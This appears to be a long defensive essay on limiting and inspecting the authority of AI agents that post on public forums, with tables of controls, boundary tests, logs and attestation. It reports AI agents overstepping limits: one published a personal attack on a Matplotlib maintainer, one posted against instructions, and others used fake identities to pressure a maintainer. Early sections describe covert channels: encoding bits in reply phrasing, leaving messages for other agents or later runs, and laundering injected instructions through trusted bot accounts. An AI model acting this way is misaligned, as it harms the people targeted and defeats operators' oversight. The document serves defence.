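Even under a strict posting rule, a public post can deliver data or instructions to someone who isn't taking part in the conversation. Suppose the forum agent could phrase each reply in 16 equally natural ways, and an accomplice knew which number each phrasing stood for. No reader would notice anything odd, but each reply would carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 32 replies could leak a 128-bit key. That would take less than a day at 40 replies a day, or four days under a limit of ten. Rate limits slow such a leak, but the only dependable way to prevent it is to never give the agent the key.

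Fixing where an agent can post makes it harder for an attacker to collect leaked data. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that GitHub App credentials can limit a program to chosen repositories, but do not limit its access to public ones. The agent can then leak data to any public repository. Some personal tokens even allow it to create a new one. If a separate job posts every reply in the thread that started the run, the agent can't choose to post somewhere that only the attacker is watching.

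Agents can also coordinate through what they post. If two agents run on separate machines with no connection between them, but both can edit the same public wiki, one can leave text there for the other to read later. The wiki then connects them even though no network rule covers it. A single agent can pass text to its later runs through a thread that it rereads each time. Even if the operator clears its memory between runs, the thread still contains whatever an earlier run wrote under a stranger's influence.

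An operator should therefore treat an agent's own posts as untrusted text when any agent reads them. GitHub's filter lets an operator list an account under `trusted-bots`, and then treats everything that account writes as approved. If the maintainer lists the forum agent there, a stranger can persuade the agent to repeat an instruction in a reply, and the instruction gains a trust level that the stranger's own post would not have had. The bug agent might then read the instruction even with the filter fully switched on. Maintainers can also promote a post with a label or an emoji reaction, so an agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't be able to add those labels or react from a maintainer's account.

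### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An agent can do some harm without private data or a hidden message. In February 2026 an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. By Shambaugh's account, he had closed the agent's proposed code change because the project wanted a human contributor. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI contributors and speculated about his motives. It had looked up his past work on the project to support its case. It later posted an apology.

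The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the agent as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator said that it ran with little supervision, that nobody had told it to write the post, and that nobody had read the post before it appeared. The agent's personality file encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. An anonymous account is hard to check, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down any part in the attack. But even by that account, a person gave the agent a combative character and a place to publish, then didn't monitor what it wrote.

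Limiting the agent to public data would have changed nothing, because a maintainer's contributions to an open-source project are public. Many people would also consider its permission to write on GitHub and a blog harmless. Restricting it to a fixed set of places to post would have kept its accusations off the blog. It could still have posted them in the thread about its rejected change, but Matplotlib's maintainers could have hidden them there, which they couldn't do on the agent's own site.

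### Unsanctioned posts and invented people

AI laboratories and government testers have seen agents misuse public posting too. An OpenAI model posted to public GitHub against its instructions. In July 2026, agents in runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used fake identities to pressure a maintainer.

Restricting the OpenAI model's permissions could have prevented its post. The model had instructions not to post but was still able to, and removing that ability works whatever a model decides to do. The operator can also keep the instruction, mainly because it makes a breach easy to recognise.

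Limiting an agent's permissions can partly prevent it from faking identities. An agent needs several accounts to appear as several people, and opening them usually requires a browser, an email address and network access. An agent whose comments all go through one posting job has only one account. It can still claim in a comment to be a user with the same problem, or say that its colleagues are getting impatient. If the posting job adds a label to every comment, outside the model's control, the maintainer can at least see that a program wrote the text and who runs it. GitHub's job adds a footer that names the workflow, which could serve this purpose if it also included a way to reach the operator. Outsiders would still need a way to verify that a label is genuine.

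Pressure also depends on volume. A maintainer can ignore one insistent comment fairly easily, but 30 of them take up an evening. A limit on total posts does little to prevent this, because an agent that may write 40 comments a day can direct all 40 at the same person. The operator could instead allow two replies to any one person per day, and none after a maintainer has closed the thread or asked the agent to stop. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, since it only has to check names, dates and the state of the thread. If the agent can use several accounts, the limits must cover their combined posts.

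### Matching controls to harms

Each control works against some of these harms and leaves others almost untouched.

| Harm | Main control | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private text appears in a post | Public-only data | Somebody wrongly marks private material as public |
| The agent publishes on a site nobody approved | Fixed destinations, with no other credential | It writes the same text in a permitted thread |
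| Many posts press one person | Limits per person and per thread | One post does the harm |
| One agent appears as several people | One account with a label added by code | The text contains false claims about its author |
| Posts carry hidden data or instructions | Public-only data; agents' posts count as untrusted | Agents exchange public information unnoticed |
| A reply gives false advice or attacks somebody | Review before posting, retraction afterwards | A reviewer misses it, or people read it first |

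SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists restricting what agents can post publicly among Noma's recommendations. Limiting the form and quantity of posts is easy, but restricting their content is harder because somebody has to decide what the text means. Human review is the best check available for a post that names a person. A simple rule could hold for review any reply that mentions somebody outside the thread or follows a maintainer's refusal. The forum agent would probably trigger this rule rarely enough for the maintainer to read every case carefully.

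How much of the harm an operator can undo depends on what the agent posted. If the agent publishes a password, the operator can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. If it publishes a customer's bug report, deleting the post only limits how many more people read it. GitHub emails new comments to people who follow a thread, so some copies go out within minutes, and search engines or archives may keep others. The operator can correct a false accusation, but people who saw it may never see the correction.

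Before the agent starts work, the operator should plan how to retract its posts. Readers need a visible way to report a post, and someone must be able to stop the agent and hide its posts without waiting for its next run. The operator should keep a private copy of any hidden post for the person affected and publish any correction where the original appeared. A person should write the apology, or at least read it before it is published, because an apology the agent posts unsupervised gives little assurance about its next post.

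### Harms that permissions cannot remove

A permission covers an operation on a resource, such as creating a reply in a particular thread. A helpful reply and a cruel one are the same operation on the same resource, so a rule that permits one permits the other. It also permits false advice, unfair accusations and misleading arguments for a code change. As long as the agent writes freely, what it writes depends on the model. The operator could remove nearly all of this harm by limiting the agent to ten prepared answers, but the agent could then handle only ten kinds of question.

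The case for relying on the model here is that its training affects every reply, including those no reviewer reads. Many harmful replies also do limited damage, and the operator can correct them. A safeguard that usually works is more acceptable for preventing rude comments than for protecting a key to the build machine, where one failure can give an attacker control of every later release.

How reliable the agent has to be depends on how much it posts. The forum agent writes 40 replies a day, or 14,600 a year. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is abusive and the replies are independent. The agent would then write an average of 1.46 abusive replies a year, with about a 77% chance of at least one. At one in 100,000, that chance falls to about 14%. Both rates are invented, and real replies probably wouldn't be independent, since one hostile thread can provoke several bad ones. To measure a rate as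 low as one in 10,000, an operator would need tens of thousands of test replies, in tests that include hostile users and rejected proposals.

It is also risky to rely on an agent's behaviour alone. OpenAI's model posted against its instructions, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh had not been told to do so, according to its operator. Behaviour also depends on the operator's choices. An agent told to be polite and accept a maintainer's decision is probably safer than one told to stand its ground, but neither instruction guarantees how the agent will behave.

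An agent's operator selects the model, writes its instructions, decides how much to review and can switch the agent off. Operator liability, meaning that the operator answers for the harm an agent's posts cause, gives the operator a reason to do these things well. The agent itself has no money to pay damages and no reputation to live with. If only the person attacked suffers from a harmful post, the operator has little reason to spend time on these choices. Shambaugh had to deal with an attack that required almost nothing from the agent's operator.

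An operator can't foresee everything a model will write, particularly when a stranger has manipulated it. That is a fair argument against punishing an operator for the first bad post as if they had written it on purpose, but a much weaker one against a duty to supervise the agent, remove harmful posts quickly and pay for damage that ordinary care would have prevented. After February 2026, an operator who gives an agent a combative personality and lets it publish a blog without review can hardly call a personal attack unforeseeable.

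The company that supplies the model or the platform may also be partly responsible. In the dispute over GitLost, critics blamed the person who supplied the token, while Noma blamed the system that let the data through. A small operator can't retrain a model that turns hostile after a refusal, but the model's developer may be able to. A hobbyist may be unable to pay for serious harm, and strict liability could discourage people from running useful agents on small forums. A reasonable division would hold operators responsible for permissions, instructions and supervision, and suppliers responsible for faults that a careful operator could not have found.

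Liability works only if the injured person can find the operator. Shambaugh at first had only an account name, and the operator chose when to come forward and how much to reveal. A platform could require a working contact before it lets an agent post, and keep the operator's legal name private unless somebody brings a serious complaint. That would protect hobbyists who prefer not to publish their names and give the next maintainer who is harmed somebody to write to.

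## How can operators and outsiders inspect the boundary?

When an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, he could see the post and an account name, but not who ran the agent or what else it could access. Operators can know almost as little about their own systems. Cline's staff, for example, checked a page that showed no active npm tokens while the exposed token still worked.

A boundary is inspectable if people can find out which component holds each authority, where software enforces the boundary, and whether it held on a given occasion. The claim "Our agent can only post replies" describes the agent's authority but gives readers no way to check it.

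### Declared policy, tests and records

Declared policy is what is written in the configuration files and permission pages. Tested effective policy is what happens when somebody attempts a call. Records show what the components did in a past run.

An agent's declared permissions can differ from its actual access. In GitLost, the permissions in the workflow file didn't show what the extra token could read. A test that requested a private README would have exposed the difference before the agent went live, and a record of tool calls could have shown the fetch afterwards.

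None of the three can replace the others. A test result is weak evidence about the current boundary if somebody has changed a token since, and a month of clean records may only mean that nobody attacked.

### Reading the configuration

Operators should keep an agent's permissions in a text file under version control. The history then shows who changed which line and when, and a second person can review a change before it takes effect.

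GitHub's *Security Best Practices* advises people to assess the compiled file of an agentic workflow to understand its actual permissions. In the typical workflow described in GitHub's *Compilation Process*, the agent's job and the job that scans its output both have read-only permissions. GitHub sets permissions separately for each job and does not change them while the job runs, so the scanning model cannot acquire the posting job's rights. The compiled file also lists a concluding job that a short description of safe outputs would leave out. This job updates comments and handles failures, and it has write permissions too.

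According to GitHub's *Workflow Structure*, the compiled file starts with a header that lists the name of every secret and outside action the workflow uses. But the reader can't tell from a secret's name which repositories the token can access.

The compiler also compares each new version with the previous one. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires a warning when a workflow gains a new secret, when it gains or loses an outside action, or when its trigger changes from `pull_request` to the more dangerous `pull_request_target`. The compiler still produces the file, so the warning helps only if somebody reads it. Operators can turn the check off with one setting. Seven secret names are exempt, including `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN` and `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`. An operator who stored a token with broad access under either name would get no warning. GitLost depended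 on a token with that kind of access.

OpenClaw has several commands for the same purpose.

| Command | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw sandbox explain` | The sandbox settings and tool lists in force, and where they came from | Whether a forbidden call really fails |
| `openclaw security audit` | Known risky settings and combinations | Live checks, unless the operator adds `--deep` |
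| `openclaw policy check` | Current settings against the operator's written requirements | The agents' credential stores |
| `openclaw policy compare` | Whether one policy file is at least as strict as another | Everything about the running system |

The audit is useful mainly for catching settings that look harmless individually but are risky in combination. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* lists a warning for an agent that has no file-writing tools but still has an unconfined shell, and another finding for agents that can reach each other's sessions because nobody narrowed the default. The `--fix` option tightens file permissions and closes open chat groups, but it doesn't replace keys or disable tools. Operators can suppress a finding they have accepted, but it stays in the detailed output along with a notice that nobody can suppress, so later readers can tell that someone filtered the report.

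An operator can require, for example, that OpenClaw deny `exec`, `process`, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`. According to OpenClaw's *Policy*, `policy check` looks for settings that depart from such requirements but does not enforce them on tool calls. If the check fails, the agent keeps running with the same tools unless the operator has made a passing check a condition of release.

A clean check produces a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. According to OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state*, the hash covers the policy, the observed settings, the findings and the result, but not the time of the check, so the same state always gives the same hash. The operator records the hash, and `openclaw policy watch` repeats the check every two seconds by default and reports any difference. An organisation can also use `policy compare` to confirm that a team's file is no weaker than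 the organisation's baseline, though OpenClaw's *Run and configure policy checks* states that this compares only the two files.

### Tests that attempt a forbidden call

Software may not behave as its configuration suggests. When Jing compared a model of a sandbox with the real one, their results often differed on individual cases. So the maintainer should also make the forbidden calls and see whether they fail.

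A script should make these calls in the agent's place, using the agent's container and credentials, because it will send each request without judging it. If the maintainer asks the agent to read the private repository and it declines, the test has measured the model's judgement rather than its access, and a more persuasive stranger may get it to comply.

Tests of the boundary should pair each forbidden call with a permitted one. If the script can't read the private repository, it should still be able to read the public documentation. Otherwise the refusal may only mean that the token has expired. The tests should also cover every route to the same result, because a web request from the shell may still post a reply when the `reply` tool is blocked. After withdrawing a credential, the operator should try to use it. At Cline, this would have revealed the still-working npm token a week before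 somebody used it to publish.

It also helps to confirm which rule stopped the call. When a sandbox tool policy blocks a call, OpenClaw records the sandbox mode in the gateway's log, along with whether an allow rule or a deny rule was responsible. If the call failed without a log entry of this kind, something else stopped it, perhaps a fault that somebody will soon fix.

For a rule in ordinary code, one refusal per route and version is fairly good evidence. A safeguard that uses a model, such as GitHub's AI scan, needs many more tests. Suppose it blocks all *n* test attacks. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

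(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. After 300 blocked attacks, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Even that applies only to independent attacks of the kind tested, and a real attacker will look for another kind.

### Permissions spread over several agents

Testing the forum agent and the bug agent separately would not reveal a path that runs through both. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes finding such paths by static analysis, which works from lists of permissions without running the agents.

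The analysis arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, and so on. For two actions on different resources *a* and *b*, let *D* be the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources. The distance between the actions is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 set by the more sensitive of the two resources. The distance is large when the resources belong to distant parts of the organisation.

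Next, the analysis identifies places where one agent can write something that another can read. The strength of the first agent's influence is the greatest distance between anything it can write and anything the second can read. If this strength reaches the organisation's chosen threshold, the analysis draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. For agents that can message each other directly, it covers influence in both directions, because even a reply to a one-way request can carry an injection.

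The analysis then credits each agent with everything that the agents downstream of it can do, and applies three checks:

- no agent's combined actions span more than a set distance;
- the organisation has approved every arrow;
- no set of agents forms a prohibited combination, such as one agent influencing another's decision to grant it access.

The paper works through an invented company with ten agents. Five ordered pairs of agents share a resource that one writes and the other reads, and four of these links are strong enough to count. Two agents exceed the distance limit. The analysis also flags two pairs in which both agents are within the limit. In one of these pairs, an agent requesting access to a release can write the evidence that the other agent reads before deciding whether to grant it. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately could easily approve both agents.

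The example was built to produce each type of finding, so it shows how the method works but not how often its findings would be correct. The paper reports no test on a real deployment.

The running example gives some idea of its behaviour. Suppose the forum and documentation are in a public branch, and the private repository and developers' notes are in a private one. We set *F* to 1 for public resources and 1.75 for private ones, and use the paper's threshold of about 0.22 and distance limit of 0.5.

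| Pair of resources | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Forum and documentation | 1 × 2^−3 | 0.125 |
| Forum and private repository | 1.75 × 2^−1 | 0.875 |
| Forum and developers' notes | 1.75 × 2^−1 | 0.875 |

The bug agent can read the private repository and reads the threads where the forum agent writes, so there is an arrow of strength 0.875 from the forum agent to the bug agent. There is no arrow in the other direction, because the forum agent can't read the notes. If somebody later gives it access to them, the analysis will show a second arrow, which is an influence that nobody has approved and a path by which private code could reach the forum.

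But the analysis also flags the safer arrangement. The bug agent reads both the forum and the private repository, a distance of 0.875, so it exceeds the limit even before anyone adds the second arrow. The maintainer would have to raise the limit. If the maintainer also declared that the public and private branches must stay separate, the analysis would flag the two agents as a prohibited combination even with the one-way flow. The paper describes the method as deliberately conservative, and it may produce more warnings than a small company will investigate.

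The analysis can also miss things. Distance depends only on where a resource is, so reading a file and deleting it count the same. The analysis doesn't account for time or the order of events. Like the Rule of Two, it also depends on a complete list of resources, so Cline's setup could have passed if the list had left out the build cache.

### Logs at the boundary

GitHub logs activity at each point where it enforces a rule. According to GitHub, the firewall logs network destinations, the model proxy logs information about model requests and responses, and the tool gateway logs tool calls. GitHub also monitors sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables.

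An investigator often needs several of these records. In a leak like GitLost, the firewall's log would probably look normal, because the agent used only permitted connections. To prove the leak, the investigator would need both the tool gateway's log, which could show that the agent fetched a file from a private repository, and the stored request, which would show the same text in a public comment.

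For every run with the firewall on, GitHub saves a package with the network log, an audit trail and a snapshot of the network policy. An investigator can use the snapshot to check a connection against the rule in force at the time, which may differ from today's. GitHub deletes the file of the agent's requests after 90 days, so an operator who may need it later has to keep a copy.

A program outside the agent's container should write the log, and the agent should hold no credential for the place that stores it. The agent's own reports don't count as a log, because a sentence such as "I consulted only public documentation" is model output that a stranger may have influenced.

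A hash chain makes later changes detectable. If *eᵢ* is a new entry and *H* a hash function, the program stores with each entry the value

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Each hash in the log depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate all of them, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to somebody else. The chain can't reveal events that nobody logged. If an agent sends data through an unmonitored route, the hashes will still be correct even though the log is incomplete.

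Logs can also contain the private data that the boundary should protect. According to OpenClaw, a clean policy check does not prove that logs, transcripts or memory files contain no secrets or personal data. To limit that exposure, the operator can publish the log's latest hash as a commitment to its contents and show the entries only to an investigator.

### What outsiders can check

Forum readers usually have neither the configuration nor the logs. They may have other evidence, but what it proves varies a good deal.

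| Evidence | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bot label on an account | Someone has declared the account automated | Who runs it and what else it can do |
| Attribution footer | The post names a workflow | Whether somebody copied the footer |
| Signed agent identity | The holder of a certain key signed the message | Whether a stranger influenced the text |
| Published permission statement | What the operator claims | Whether the claim is true |
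| Outside audit | What an auditor found on a given date | What has changed since |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine loaded | Whether that software is safe |

Bot labels and footers are easy to add and help honest operators most. Operators who want their agent to pass as a person will leave them out, so a missing label isn't evidence that a human wrote the post. A footer can also be missing by accident. GitHub adds one to posts that go through its built-in safe outputs, but a custom job that calls GitHub's API directly has to add its own. If a post lacks the footer and its metadata, a search for the workflow's posts will miss it.

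A signed identity is harder to fake. The operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The posting job uses the secret key to sign each reply along with its thread and time, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Signing the thread and time prevents anyone from reusing an old signature on a copy elsewhere. The posting job should hold the secret key rather than the agent, because a stranger who took over an agent with the key could sign anything. The job will still sign a manipulated reply if it passes the other checks. Shambaugh would have known whom to contact if the post had carried a signature linked to a verified operator, but the signature wouldn't have made the post fairer.

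Hardware attestation relies on a chip that calculates a hash of the software as a machine loads it. An outsider sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, which shows that the answer is new. The outsider then compares the hash with the hash of a program whose code experts have examined. A match is strong evidence that the machine loaded that program, provided the chip and its maker are trustworthy. The operator could still have a second machine with the same forum account. A match also provides little evidence about a language model that runs on another company's servers, unless those servers provide attestation too.

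OpenClaw calls the hash from its policy check an "attestation", but it is much weaker evidence than attestation usually provides. The machine being inspected calculates the hash itself, so an intruder who controls the machine could report whatever hash the operator expects.

An auditor can learn more than these signs show by reading the configuration, attempting the forbidden calls and examining the logs. However, tools record policy checks in different formats. Lenz (2026), in *An Interoperable Attestation Format for Policy-as-Code Compliance Evidence*, argues that this makes audits harder and proposes a common format. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard.

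The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most of their developers shared little information about safety and evaluations. The index covers products, but much of the authority discussed here depends on how each operator sets a product up, so someone who meets an agent on a forum would also need a statement from its operator.

### A boundary statement for the forum agent

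The company could put its statement on one page. This version assumes the forum agent runs on GitHub and the bug agent runs on a private OpenClaw gateway.

| Authority | Holder | Credential | Enforcement point | Log | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the forum and documentation | Forum agent | Read-only token, held by the tool gateway | Token's scope and the gateway's repository limit | Tool gateway | Request a decoy file from the private repository |
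| Post one reply in the thread that started the run | Posting job | Write token for that job | Posting job's code | Stored request and job log | Submit two replies; name another thread |
| Update comments and handle failures | Concluding job | Write token for that job | Job's permissions and settings | Job log | Make a run fail and look for public text |
| Use the language model | Forum agent, through the proxy | Model key, held by the proxy | Model proxy | Model proxy | Search the agent's container for the key |
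| Connect to other sites | Forum agent, if the site is on the list | None | Firewall | Firewall | Request an unlisted address |
| Run commands | Forum agent, inside its container | None | Container | Container monitoring | Try to read credentials outside the container |
| Read private code | Bug agent | Separate read-only token | Separate gateway and machine | Private gateway | Tell the bug agent's tools to post on the forum |
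| Publish releases | Release job | Publishing token | Separate job with no shared cache | Release log | Plant a harmless file in the agent's job and look for it in the release |
| Change these rules | Maintainer | Maintainer's account | Review before a change takes effect | Version history | Try to approve a change from the agent's account |

The page should also include a date, a contact who can stop the agent, the hash of the compiled workflow file and the latest result of each test. It should identify any test that has never been run.

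The last three rows list authority that the forum agent doesn't have. They are included because someone has to name the private repository and the release job before anyone can test whether the agent can reach them. Writing the release row would have made Cline's maintainers ask what the triage and release jobs shared.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The statement could help an attacker, because it names the component that holds the publishing token and the point that an intruder would have to get past. Microsoft's researchers, for instance, needed the code of Claude Code's GitHub add-on to find its flaw.

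However, they reported the flaw, and Anthropic closed it. Openness also helped Khan find Cline's weakness, but Cline didn't act on his reports in time. An operator who publishes a boundary statement therefore also needs someone to handle the reports that come in.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include open design, the rule that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. A main protection that works only while it stays secret therefore probably needs replacing. The rule also gives a reasonable test for what to publish. The company can disclose that a token can't open the private repository, because the token is just as safe once attackers know this. It can keep private the list of words that sends a draft to human review, because an attacker who has the list can choose other words. It can also withhold passwords, the location of decoy files and any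 flaw it has not yet repaired.

### Whether the published policy is the one running

An operator's published statement can differ from what it actually runs, through dishonesty or because nobody updated the page. GitHub's system offers some protection against accidental mismatches. Each run checks whether the compiled file is up to date, and GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* describes a hash that can detect settings changed between compilation and execution. The hash covers the settings at the top of the workflow file, but the agent's written instructions load when the run starts, so somebody can change them without recompiling. In a public repository, an outsider can see that change in the file's history, but can't see what a secret token gives access to.

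Published instructions are poor evidence of behaviour, because models can respond differently to the same prompt. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) gave language models forum posts that another user had challenged and measured how often the models declined to respond. With the same prompts and posts, the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 percentage points across nine communities. In one Reddit community, Claude's command-line agent declined 32% of challenges under its default model name and 7% with a specific later version selected. The default name can point to a new version without notice. The 32% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the difference almost disappeared on Moltbook.

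The researchers also told models to decline every challenge. Claude did so in 93.5% of cases and Llama in 94.2%, so an operator who published that instruction as a guarantee of silence would have been wrong about one time in sixteen. A posting job that accepts at most one comment enforces that limit whichever model is used, so the operator's statement should rely on limits of that kind and include the model's name and instructions only as background.

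Outsiders can test a few of the claims. With the maintainer's permission, an outsider could ask the forum agent to reply in a different thread and see where the reply appears. But if the agent declines to open a private file, the outsider can't tell whether a permission stopped it or the model refused. Only somebody with access to the agent's container and credentials can find out. For a help forum, a public workflow file and a maintainer who answers questions may be enough. If the same agent could reach a release key, its users would have good reason to want an independent auditor to try the forbidden calls.
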